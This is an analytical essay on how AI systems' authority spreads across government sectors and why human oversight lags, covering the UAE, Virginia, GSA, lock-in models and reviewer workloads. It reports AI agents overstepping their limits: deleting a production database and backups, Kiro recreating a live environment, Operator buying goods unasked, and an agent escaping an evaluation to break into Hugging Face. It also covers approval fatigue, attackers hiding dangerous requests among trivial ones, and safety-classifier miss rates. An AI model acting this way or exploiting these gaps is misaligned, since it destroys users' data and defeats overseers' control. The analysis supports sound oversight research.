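The United Arab Emirates began extending AI across its government by announcing a target in April 2026. Half of all federal sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents within two years, according to Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026).

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for the project and a shared platform called FedAI, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). Seventeen partners are to supply AI tools and technology through the platform. The government also announced Mira, an assistant that will let people request services in their own words from March 2027. Nine technology companies will help train more than 80,000 federal employees, according to Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide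 adoption of Agentic AI*. These announcements give the number of partners and trainees but not the share of services that agents already run, so they don't show how close the government is to half.

An executive at WebEngage, a software company, told Khaleej Times that the plan would involve "a network of coordinated AI agents" across ministries rather than one large system. The executive is an outsider, but the description fits what Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October. In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, he explained that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions. The first agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support.

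AI's share of government can grow without any single agent growing. Once FedAI exists, each ministry that wants an agent can use models and infrastructure the government has already provided. These are again economies of scope, but here they belong to the platform, and the government can in principle remove one agent and keep the rest.

Something similar has happened at Dubai's electricity and water utility, which belongs to the emirate rather than the federal government. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, relays the utility's claim that it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in less than 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 rely on the same framework for reconciling payments. These are customer services, such as switching on a new household's supply, so the claim doesn't show whether AI schedules the utility's pumps or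 power stations.

The UAE also set limits before it began. Al Olama said the government had mapped its services and found that about 30% carried more risk than it would accept. He called any decision that affects a person's livelihood a red line. The example region never drew up such a list, so its council can only ask whether the next sector looks reasonable. The firmness of the UAE's red line will depend on what counts as a decision. A tax audit can ruin a small business, so an agent that selects whom to audit has some influence over livelihoods even if an official signs the final demand.

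### Extension that nobody decided on

Officials in Hangzhou and the UAE approved new uses of AI. A system's scope can also grow because somebody forgets to revoke a permission or grants more than they realise.

Suppose the example region's water company lets the grid system stop and start its pumps during a drought, in case power runs short. The drought ends and nobody removes the access. The next spring, a grid engineer tells the system to reduce the evening peak, and it does so by moving the pumping to the night. The engineer was thinking about power stations, and the water company believes its own staff still set the schedule. The system now controls part of a second sector without a contract or a vote. An expiry date on the emergency access would have prevented this.

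In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in published reports of failures. They coded 695 incidents in which an AI agent's dealings with people went wrong, and classed 44 as "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that users delegated for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. In 16 of the 44, a person was involved in each contribution the agent made. In the other 28, the agent took the lead, and people only assigned the task, approved proposals or watched.

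In one of the 16, Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

In another incident in the collection, a permission was too broad from the start. A coding agent on a routine task found an access token that a company had issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed its holder to delete live data, and within about nine seconds the agent had destroyed the company's production database and its backups. Wang and colleagues use this case to illustrate how little time people may have to intervene. It also shows that a system can have authority that nobody knows about until the system uses it.

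The 44 cases show that unplanned extension happens, but not how often. Both repositories that Wang and colleagues searched collect publicly reported cases of harm or controversy. If the example region's grid system switched the pumps to running at night and everything went well, nobody would file a report. The count therefore probably misses most extensions that draw no public attention, including any that leave people better off.

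The search also missed some reported cases. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside, they found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search would have missed about 228 in all, roughly a quarter of the relevant incidents. Overextension makes up about 12% of the incidents in which agents took the lead and 4% of the others, but Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such differences because the counts reflect what people reported.

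One case cited as overextension at high autonomy involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, though accounts of it conflict. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, went down in mainland China. GeekWire reports that the Financial Times cited four people who said that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, drawing on the same Financial Times report, adds that Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but Amazon's set-up treated it as an extension of an engineer with unusually broad permissions, so the change went through without that approval.

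Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", though a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had occurred elsewhere in Amazon. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

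The two sides disagree more about whom to blame than about how Kiro got its authority. A misconfigured role can give a system scope that nobody meant it to have. Amazon is right that an engineer or a simple script with the same role could have done the same damage, and the case is no evidence that Kiro was seeking more power. But people had granted those permissions with an engineer in mind, who might have hesitated before deleting a live system. An agent that inherits the role may lack the judgement that justified granting them.

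An agent can also use the access its user gave it to do more than the user asked. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen with his card for about $31.

### What stands in the way

Several rules and habits make it harder for an AI system to enter a new sector, but they do less to limit the growth of its authority within one. For example, data-protection law and procurement rules would not help much if the water company's engineers stopped reading the schedules they sign.

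Data-protection law matters most where sectors hold information about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. This would make it hard to combine bus journeys, insurance records and infection status on one card without a specific legal basis. But water pressure and power-station output are not personal data, so the regulation would hardly slow the example region's move from electricity to water. It would matter much more in the fourth year, when the system begins to handle patients' movements.

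Sector licences usually bind the company that runs a service. A water company answers to its regulator for water quality whether staff or software controls the pumps. The company therefore has a reason to be careful, but it may not need the regulator's permission to buy the software. Licensing is a stronger obstacle where the law regulates the software itself, as it does for many medical devices. A program that recommends treatment may need approval before a hospital can use it, while one that only allocates beds and supplies may not.

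Procurement rules can force the council to invite rival bids for water, which makes them seem the most direct barrier. However, the EU's general procurement directive of 2014 has an exception for additional services that have become necessary. A public body may buy these from its existing supplier without a new tender if technical or economic reasons, such as compatibility with its existing equipment, rule out a change of supplier and the change would also cause significant inconvenience or substantial duplication of costs.

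The addition can't exceed half the value of the original contract. At the prices above, a 4 million extension to a 10 million contract would fall within that limit, and the parallel directive for utilities sets no such limit. A rival could still challenge the council's claim that the addition was necessary, but the more the grid system shares with the water system, the more easily the council can justify skipping the competition.

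Rivalry between agencies may be the hardest obstacle to remove with a better contract. Tsai and colleagues found that Chinese city departments tended to promote their own interests and hold their data in isolated "islands". To counter this, Hangzhou considers how much data each of its 101 departments and localities uploads when it appraises officials each year. The mayor severely criticises the head of any that uploads too little, which hurts that person's chances of promotion.

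Few councils elsewhere have that much power over the agencies involved. If the example region's water company has its own board and its own regulator, it can refuse for years to share its pump data, even if the data would help the grid engineers. Refusing would slow the spread of the system's authority, but it could also do harm. Zhengzhou had used smart-city technology for years when torrential rain hit in July 2021, but Tsai and colleagues report that divisions within its bureaucracy still hampered information sharing between departments. The city's monitoring and flood-control systems performed poorly, and many people were killed or injured.

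## How efficiency gains reinforce the expansion

A water company can refuse for years to share its pump data with grid engineers, but pressure from next year's budget is harder to resist. The third of the six claims is that the savings from extending an AI system's role give managers both the money and a reason to extend it again. This usually starts when somebody writes the savings into a budget.

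### How a saving becomes a commitment

In the example region, the AI system saves 6 million in its first year managing electricity. The treasurer cuts the electricity department's second-year budget by that amount and spends the money on school repairs. The department can no longer pay the people who used to schedule the power stations, so most of them leave, which also makes it harder to withdraw the system. Meanwhile, the average power cut has shortened from three hours to one, and the regulator makes one hour the new standard. With the staff it has left, the department can meet that standard only by using the system.

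The council then asks the water company to cut its costs by 5% and match the grid's repair times. The company's managers could renegotiate contracts or reorganise the work, but either would take a year or two of argument. They choose to extend the grid's AI system to the pumps because it is the only option already tried nearby, and the next budget assumes another 6 million in savings.

The treasurer wants money for schools and the regulator wants shorter power cuts, and neither has to be keen on AI for the loop to continue. Either could break it. The treasurer could leave the 6 million with the department, which could then keep some schedulers in practice, or the regulator could keep the three-hour standard, which the old way of working would still meet.

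### When the next sector pays

For the loop to continue, the next sector has to save more than it costs to connect and to check. Let $s$ be the yearly saving in that sector, $K$ the one-off cost of integration, $r$ the yearly cost of reviewing the system's decisions there, and $T$ the number of years the council looks ahead. The extension pays if

$$Ts > K + Tr$$

Water passes easily. Integration costs 4 million, and ten more reviewers at 80,000 each would cost 0.8 million a year, so a saving of 6 million covers both within the first year.

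Suppose, though, that traffic signals would save only 1 million a year, with the same costs. Over five years the council would save 5 million and spend 8 million, so it should stop expanding the system. If it hires no new reviewers, the cost falls to 4 million and the extension saves more than it costs. The example region never adds reviewers, so it can keep extending the system into sectors that would cost more than they save if it paid for proper checking.

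When the council decides, $s$ is only a forecast. Savings elsewhere can support that forecast, but how strongly depends on who measured them and what they were compared with.

### Virginia's permits and regulations

In 2022, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, set up an Office of Regulatory Management and told agencies to cut a quarter of the requirements in their regulations. The office's *End of Administration Report* (2026) claims that agencies cut 35.7% of requirements and saved citizens more than $1.4 billion a year. The trade news site PYMNTS credits agentic AI with those savings and with cutting permit times by nearly 80%.

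The dates don't fit that account, because most of the gains came before the AI review. In March 2025, *The Virginia Model of Regulatory Reform* (Broughel, 2025) already put the savings at about $1.2 billion a year. The environment department was issuing permits 70% faster, and one licensing agency had cut its processing time from 33 days to five. When Youngkin ordered the AI review that July, agencies had already streamlined 26.8% of requirements, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). Even if AI had produced every improvement after the order, it would account for only about a quarter of the cut in requirements and a seventh of the savings.

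The office gives much of the credit for faster permits to a public website that shows where each application is stuck. It describes only two agencies using AI for permits, both in pilot projects that check whether applications are complete.

Virginia also measured its own success. The office wrote the counting rules, and agencies reported their results against a starting total of 335,511 requirements. An agency could earn partial credit for making a rule less strict, as the barbers' board did when it cut required training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000. The $1.4 billion is an estimate of citizens' savings compared with the old rules. None of it goes to agency budgets, so it can't pay for the next system.

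Virginia is a better example of rising targets. A press item in the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *Regulatory Modernization Headlines* reports that Youngkin raised the reduction goal to 35% after early success. Government Technology reports that officials expected the AI tool to help agencies still short of 25%, and that the order requires agencies to use AI in the reviews they do every four years. The tool then suggested that most guidance documents could be 10% to 50% shorter, and on that basis the office told the next administration that a further 20% cut looked feasible. So a target that people had mostly met without AI became a reason to use it, and the tool's suggestions became a reason to keep cutting. The tool's authority is still small, because it recommends changes and officials decide on them.

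### A million hours at the GSA

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and buys supplies for the federal government, lost many of its staff before the savings from automation arrived. According to an opinion piece in Asia Times, the agency had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024 when it announced, in April 2026, that it planned to automate a million hours of work a year. Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) reports that the stated aim is to free staff from repetitive work for more important tasks. The agency also has a simpler reason to automate, which is that the work of the people it lost still has to be done.

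FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours* breaks down the total hours saved that deputy administrator Michael Lynch cited at a conference. AI freed about 400,000 hours, less than half the total, and the other 500,000 came from employees identifying processes the agency could improve. GSA counted the hours itself. Such savings would normally be measured against the time the work used to take, and for the 500,000 hours that figure probably comes from employees' own estimates.

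The hours also look small beside the staff cuts. At 2,080 paid hours a year, a million hours is the work of about 480 full-time employees. That would make up for a 40% cut only at an agency of about 1,200 people, and GSA was much larger. Presumably the remaining staff took on the rest of the work, or the agency stopped doing it.

GSA now uses these results to persuade other agencies to automate. It has published an automation guide for them, and a GSA official quoted in Government Executive (2026) said one aim was to show them that "it does work". But agencies also have reasons to automate that are unrelated to GSA's results. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA’s AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) notes that President Trump has issued several orders to expand federal use of AI since January 2025.

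### Keeping up with rivals

One region's savings can put pressure on its neighbours. Suppose the example region uses the 6 million it saves to cut business taxes. A neighbouring region that competes for the same factories must then cut its own taxes or risk losing factories, and buying a similar AI system is an obvious way to pay for the cut. Once both regions have done this, neither has an advantage, but the first to give up its system would have to raise its taxes alone. This pressure can act faster on firms, because a firm that can't match a rival's prices may go out of business, whereas a region loses employers slowly.

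Officials and their advisers often talk in these terms. Virginia's office warned that states that fail to find innovative uses for AI would be left behind, and it listed Texas, Indiana, Alaska and South Carolina as having adopted some version of its wider reforms. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes the head of a government-technology centre in Berlin, who said that governments that act strategically now will be in a "fundamentally stronger position", though he has an interest in their doing so. These remarks show that governments hear the argument, but not that competition has made any of them extend an AI system's authority.

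Some evidence suggests that competition does not strongly push firms to copy each other's use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about their organisations' use of AI. The share of large organisations "scaling" AI agents, meaning going beyond pilots, rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but it stayed at 22% among organisations with revenue below $1 billion. If competition forced firms to copy each other quickly, the share should have risen among smaller ones too, though many may lack the money or serve different customers.

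### How an early lead fixes a choice

Brian Arthur's 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* models lock-in with two technologies that each become more useful as more people adopt them. In the model, the order in which people choose can determine the outcome.

Suppose 20 public bodies (three utilities and 17 health agencies) choose one after another between AI systems A and B. A utility values A at 10 and B at 8, and a health agency values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a system adds 1 to its value, because users can share training and technical connections. The three utilities happen to choose first.

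| Order | Buyer | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Utility | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | Utility | 11 | 8 | A |
| 3 | Utility | 12 | 8 | A |
| 4 | Health agency | 8 + 3 = 11 | 10 | A |

The fourth buyer would prefer B if nobody had chosen yet, but A's lead outweighs that preference. The remaining 16 health agencies face an even bigger lead and also choose A. Once all 20 buyers have chosen, each health agency gets 8 + 19 = 27 from A and would get only 10 by switching to B alone. Yet if all 20 could start again together and chose B, each health agency would gain 2 and each utility would lose 2, a net gain of 28.

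A health agency chooses A against its own preference when

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{d}{r}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, $d$ is how much more it values B on its own merits (here 2), and $r$ is now the benefit from each earlier adopter (here 1). A lead of three is enough. If each new buyer were equally likely to be of either type, one system would reach that lead after nine choices on average, and chance would decide which. If $r$ were only 0.1, a system would need a lead of more than 20, which can't happen with 20 buyers.

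B could also stand for keeping human operators. Employers that choose B then draw on a shared pool of trained people, which shrinks as other employers switch to AI.

The buyers in Arthur's model choose one at a time, never revise their choice and never act together. A council that buys for every sector at once could avoid getting locked into the worse technology. Economists also disagree about how often markets settle on the worse technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was only weak evidence for the best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard's victory over a supposedly faster layout.

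### Applications written by AI

The public's use of AI can push a government to use more of it. Someone who once needed a weekend to write an appeal against a tax bill can now write one in minutes. More people appeal, the letters get longer, and the office that receives them looks for a faster way to read them.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looked for AI-driven surges in demand for government services in 12 countries. It started with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases in which a government body or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for a change in demand. In 87% of the cases, the main cause was how easily language models produce text. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

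In 21 of the 84 cases, governments responded by introducing AI tools. Most of these tools handle a single step, such as sorting comments on a British local plan by sentiment or spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 cases, governments made applying harder instead. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block submissions to a consultation.

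Schmitz and colleagues think, from experience with earlier surges, that the responses open to governments will probably stop most flooding, and that fees and similar obstacles are the quickest to introduce. If so, governments can slow the loop, because an office that can reduce the number of letters doesn't need a system to read them. But fees deter poor applicants first. A fee might also discourage somebody from writing, but it won't shorten a 4,000-page claim, and 90% of the cases involved longer or more complex submissions. In many places it is illegal to charge for a welfare application. The pressure to use AI should therefore be greatest where the law requires an office to answer everybody and forbids it to charge.

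The 84 cases can't show how common any of this is, or that AI caused the surges. Only 25 include figures over time, and in some services demand began to rise before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues also didn't measure how well the governments' responses worked.

### Faster tasks, small results

If extending the use of AI pays for itself, the gains should appear in company accounts. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's profit before interest and tax. That share had barely changed in a year, even though the share of organisations scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%. These figures are respondents' own judgements and are not audited.

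In software, gains in writing code can disappear before they reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases. Across four large app stores, the overall number of new apps rose, but people's total use of them did not.

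Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks, since people still review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, that gives

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

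where $Y$ is the final output, $A$ is the AI's work and $H$ is the human work. Starting from $A = H = 1$, doubling $A$ raises $Y$ by 21%. Even unlimited AI work raises it by only 26% if people do no more than before.

Such small gains could make a manager more cautious about the next extension, but they could also encourage it. A manager who sees 180% more code changes but only 30% more releases may blame the reviewers for the disappointing result and let the agent approve its own changes. That would be another extension, because the agent would act with less approval.

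### Extending on a promise

Expected gains seem able to keep organisations investing for some time after results disappoint. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the next year. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had, yet 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who took part can't explain it.

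This optimism may be justified, because firms may need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. The few respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of profit were about three times as likely as the others to say their firms had reorganised work around AI. Higher spending is weak evidence that organisations are delegating decisions to AI, since the tools they most often use at scale are chatbots, which may not be used to make decisions.

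When a public budget counts on savings that an AI system has not yet made, a shortfall can create pressure to expand the system. Suppose the example region's treasurer cuts 6 million from the hospital logistics budget before the system starts work, and the system saves only 2 million. The hospitals are 4 million short and have already let staff go. The treasurer can restore the money or approve another extension that is forecast to fill the gap. If the treasurer again cuts 6 million in advance and the extension saves only 2 million, the gap grows to 8 million. The region can rely on forecast savings for a few budgets, but eventually the shortfall becomes too large to pass on to the next sector.

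GSA resembles this case in that it lost many of its staff before it looked for savings in working hours. Virginia shows how a government can adopt AI because of a success that mostly came before the AI. Neither shows that expected savings alone have led a government to give an AI system control of a service. Unlike a firm, a council has no profit figure that can reveal a bad forecast. Unless it records what a service cost before the system arrived, it may never find out that the saving was small.

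## Why human oversight falls behind

Human oversight falls behind partly because the workload grows. In the example region, ten reviewers had 1,000 decisions a day to check in the first year and 4,000 by the fourth. Hiring more reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because people pay less attention to a system that is usually right, and because some risks lie between sectors, where no reviewer is looking.

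### Formal and real authority

A company's directors can overrule its managers but often approve what the managers propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

Their model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and a subordinate, who investigates the options and recommends one. The principal investigates too, and with probability $E$ she learns enough to choose for herself. If she learns nothing, she does best to accept the recommendation, because an option picked blindly could be much worse. If the subordinate finds something to recommend with probability $e$, he has real authority with probability

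$$(1-E)\,e$$

An AI system that schedules pumps always has a proposal, so $e$ is 1. If an engineer understands only one schedule in five well enough to judge it, the system has real authority over the other 80%, even though she signs every schedule.

How hard she investigates depends on what she can gain. Let $B$ be the value of her best option and $\alpha$ the share of that value she can expect from the option the subordinate prefers. She gets $B$ if she is informed and $e\alpha B$ on average if she isn't, so being informed is worth

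$$(1-e\alpha)B$$

With $e=1$, this is half of $B$ when the system's proposals are on average half as good as her best option, but only 5% of $B$ when they are 95% as good. A busy engineer therefore has good reason to check a good system less, and real authority can pass to the system without anyone being careless. The danger is that she relies on her estimate of $\alpha$, which may be out of date after an update.

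Overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, since they leave the boss less time to learn. In the model, a firm does best with somewhat overloaded bosses, because subordinates work harder on their proposals when they expect the boss to leave them alone. This benefit hardly applies to software, which doesn't lose motivation when people overrule it.

The vendor of an AI system also has some control over what the system recommends. *Behavioural feasible set* points out that the vendor's training limits which recommendations the system can produce, and that customers' instructions can change the output only within those limits. A manager who rejects one proposal and asks for another is still choosing from a range that the vendor set.

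### Ten reviewers and four sectors

Suppose each reviewer in the example region has six hours a day to check decisions, and each check takes five minutes. One reviewer can check 72 decisions a day, and ten can check 720.

| Sectors | Decisions a day | Share that ten reviewers can check | Time per decision if they check all | Reviewers needed to check all properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 72% | 3 min 36 s | 14 |
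| 2 | 2,000 | 36% | 1 min 48 s | 28 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 24% | 1 min 12 s | 42 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 18% | 54 s | 56 |

The reviewers need five minutes to judge a decision properly. By the fourth year, they have time to do that for 18% of the decisions, or to spend 54 seconds on every one. If they try to cover every decision, they have only formal authority over the outcomes.

The region could afford to close this gap. Another 46 reviewers at 80,000 each would cost about 3.7 million a year, or 15% of the 24 million it saves. But the system can make more decisions at almost no cost. If it began revising its plans every few minutes and made 100,000 decisions a day, the region would need 1,389 reviewers, costing 111 million a year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets past review.

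Often people don't need to check every decision. If 1% of decisions are bad, a random daily sample of 720 will contain about seven bad ones, and within a few weeks the region will have a good estimate of the error rate. Sampling is much less effective against rare disasters. If one decision in a year would cause a blackout, an 18% sample has only an 18% chance of including it, and finding it can prevent the blackout only if the check happens before the system acts.

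Risk-based review works better when people can tell in advance which decisions are dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument, in a response to a US government consultation, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. If the riskiest 18% of the region's decisions contained 90% of the serious errors, ten reviewers would see those errors by checking only that group. Opening a dam gate clearly belongs in it. Postponing the pumping by an hour looks harmless, but it could be dangerous if the fire brigade needs the water that evening. If the system rates the risk of its own decisions, whatever led it to make a dangerous decision may also lead it to rate that decision as safe.

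Reviewers can also save time by checking related decisions together, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. If the region's 4,000 decisions arrive as 200 plans of 20 decisions each, and a plan takes 15 minutes to check, the work takes 50 hours a day. The ten reviewers have 60 hours between them, so they could cover all four sectors if they can spot one bad decision among 19 good ones.

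### Attention to a system that is usually right

Even reviewers with enough time may not use it well. Automation complacency is the decline in human attention to a system that is usually right. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why it is so hard to avoid. Drawing on vigilance research, Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

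Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a water main leaks, a controller may run the pump harder to hold the pressure, so the gauge shows nothing unusual until the pump reaches its limit.

Even an alert operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when she monitors a computer that makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors. She can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the work because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should count when she and the computer disagree.

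That is too pessimistic for some of the region's decisions, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An engineer can confirm that a schedule keeps every reservoir above its minimum level even if she could not have found the cheapest one herself. But she would have more trouble judging whether the system's demand forecast was correct.

Later experiments measured how people respond when a system they trust is wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and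 45.5%, so expertise helped but didn't prevent the effect. The suggestions didn't come from a real product, and the study can't show how often radiologists follow bad advice in a hospital.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than at baseline. The paper also reports that people defer more to an AI system when its answer is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

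People who supervise AI agents seem to have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that still passed the automatic checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

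Before the experiment, the researchers had interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first but becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. If people need obvious failures to stay alert, the hardest system to supervise is one whose errors are rare and look plausible. But some interviewees had chosen to skip checks on work that mattered little, which would be the right choice under Aghion and Tirole's model.

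*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in a real clinical setting, offers more reassuring evidence. It compared the notes doctors wrote with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors don't seem to have simply copied what the chatbot wrote. However, the comparison doesn't show how many errors they would have caught, because notes can look alike whether or not a doctor spots bad advice.

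### Approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission before each action keeps its supervisor involved, but the requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for changing how the company's coding agent asks for permission. Users were accepting 93% of the agent's requests, and the company's later announcement put the figure at 97%.

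Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The same document cites Google DeepMind work on attackers who might cause this fatigue deliberately or show reviewers a harmless-looking summary. Someone who wanted the water system to open the wrong valve could bury that request among hundreds of trivial ones.

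Anthropic's auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier, an AI model that decides which actions to block. Auto mode allows some routine actions automatically, such as reading files. A fast filter checks riskier actions, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. Anthropic used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work to measure how many each arrangement of these stages blocked by mistake. It also tested them on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

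| Arrangement | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and slower stage | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the tool much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all permission requests. For people who had read every request carefully, it calls auto mode "arguably a regression" and says the feature can't simply replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Most users probably fall in between. We can't tell whether they are now safer without knowing how many dangerous actions tired people approve, and the published figures cover only the classifier.

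### Risks between sectors

Four sectors have six pairs, such as electricity with water and traffic with hospitals. In general, $n$ sectors have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose that each sector in the example region, and each link between two sectors, has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious failure in any year. Four teams that each review their own sector would put the chance of at least one failure at

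$$1-0.995^4 \approx 2.0\%$$

Including the six links, the chance is

$$1-0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%$$

More than half of the risk therefore falls outside all four reviews, even if every team does its job perfectly. With eight sectors and 28 links, the corresponding figures would be 3.9% and 16.5%.

Real links vary a lot. The link between traffic signals and water pumps is probably negligible, while a hospital can't run for long without electricity. Failures also aren't independent if the same AI model runs everything. They would tend to happen together, which lowers the chance of at least one failure in a year below 4.9% but raises the chance of several at once.

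The sectors were also linked when people ran them, and a single AI system might manage those links better because it has data from both sides of each one. But reviewers who examine each sector separately can't tell whether it does.

Departments also have too little reason to pay to check a link. Suppose a failure between electricity and water has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost the region 20 million, split evenly between the two departments. The expected loss is 100,000 a year, and a check costing 60,000 a year would prevent it. The check is worthwhile for the region, but each department would save only 50,000 a year, so neither will pay for it alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the same free riding can reduce monitoring when several owners share the gains from a single project. The region's council could pay for the check itself, but someone would first have to tell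 it that the link was a risk.

The cause of a failure can be hard to find. On a hot evening, the electricity system might delay water pumping to reduce peak demand. By morning a reservoir is low, and water pressure falls on a hospital's upper floors. The hospital system postpones sterilising instruments, and a surgeon has to cancel an operation. Every system has stayed within its own limits. The hospital's log lists low pressure as the cause, the water company's log records a delay requested by the electricity system, and nobody at either place can see the whole sequence. Even if both logs were perfect, someone would have to suspect a connection before comparing them.

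Even when investigators know an incident has happened, working out the details can take a lot of effort. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, recounts how an AI agent escaped an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that took place over several days. A cancelled operation would be unlikely to prompt an investigation on that scale.

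### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

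The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water or electricity. A system that only schedules pumps to save money might not qualify. The oversight duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them days before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028.

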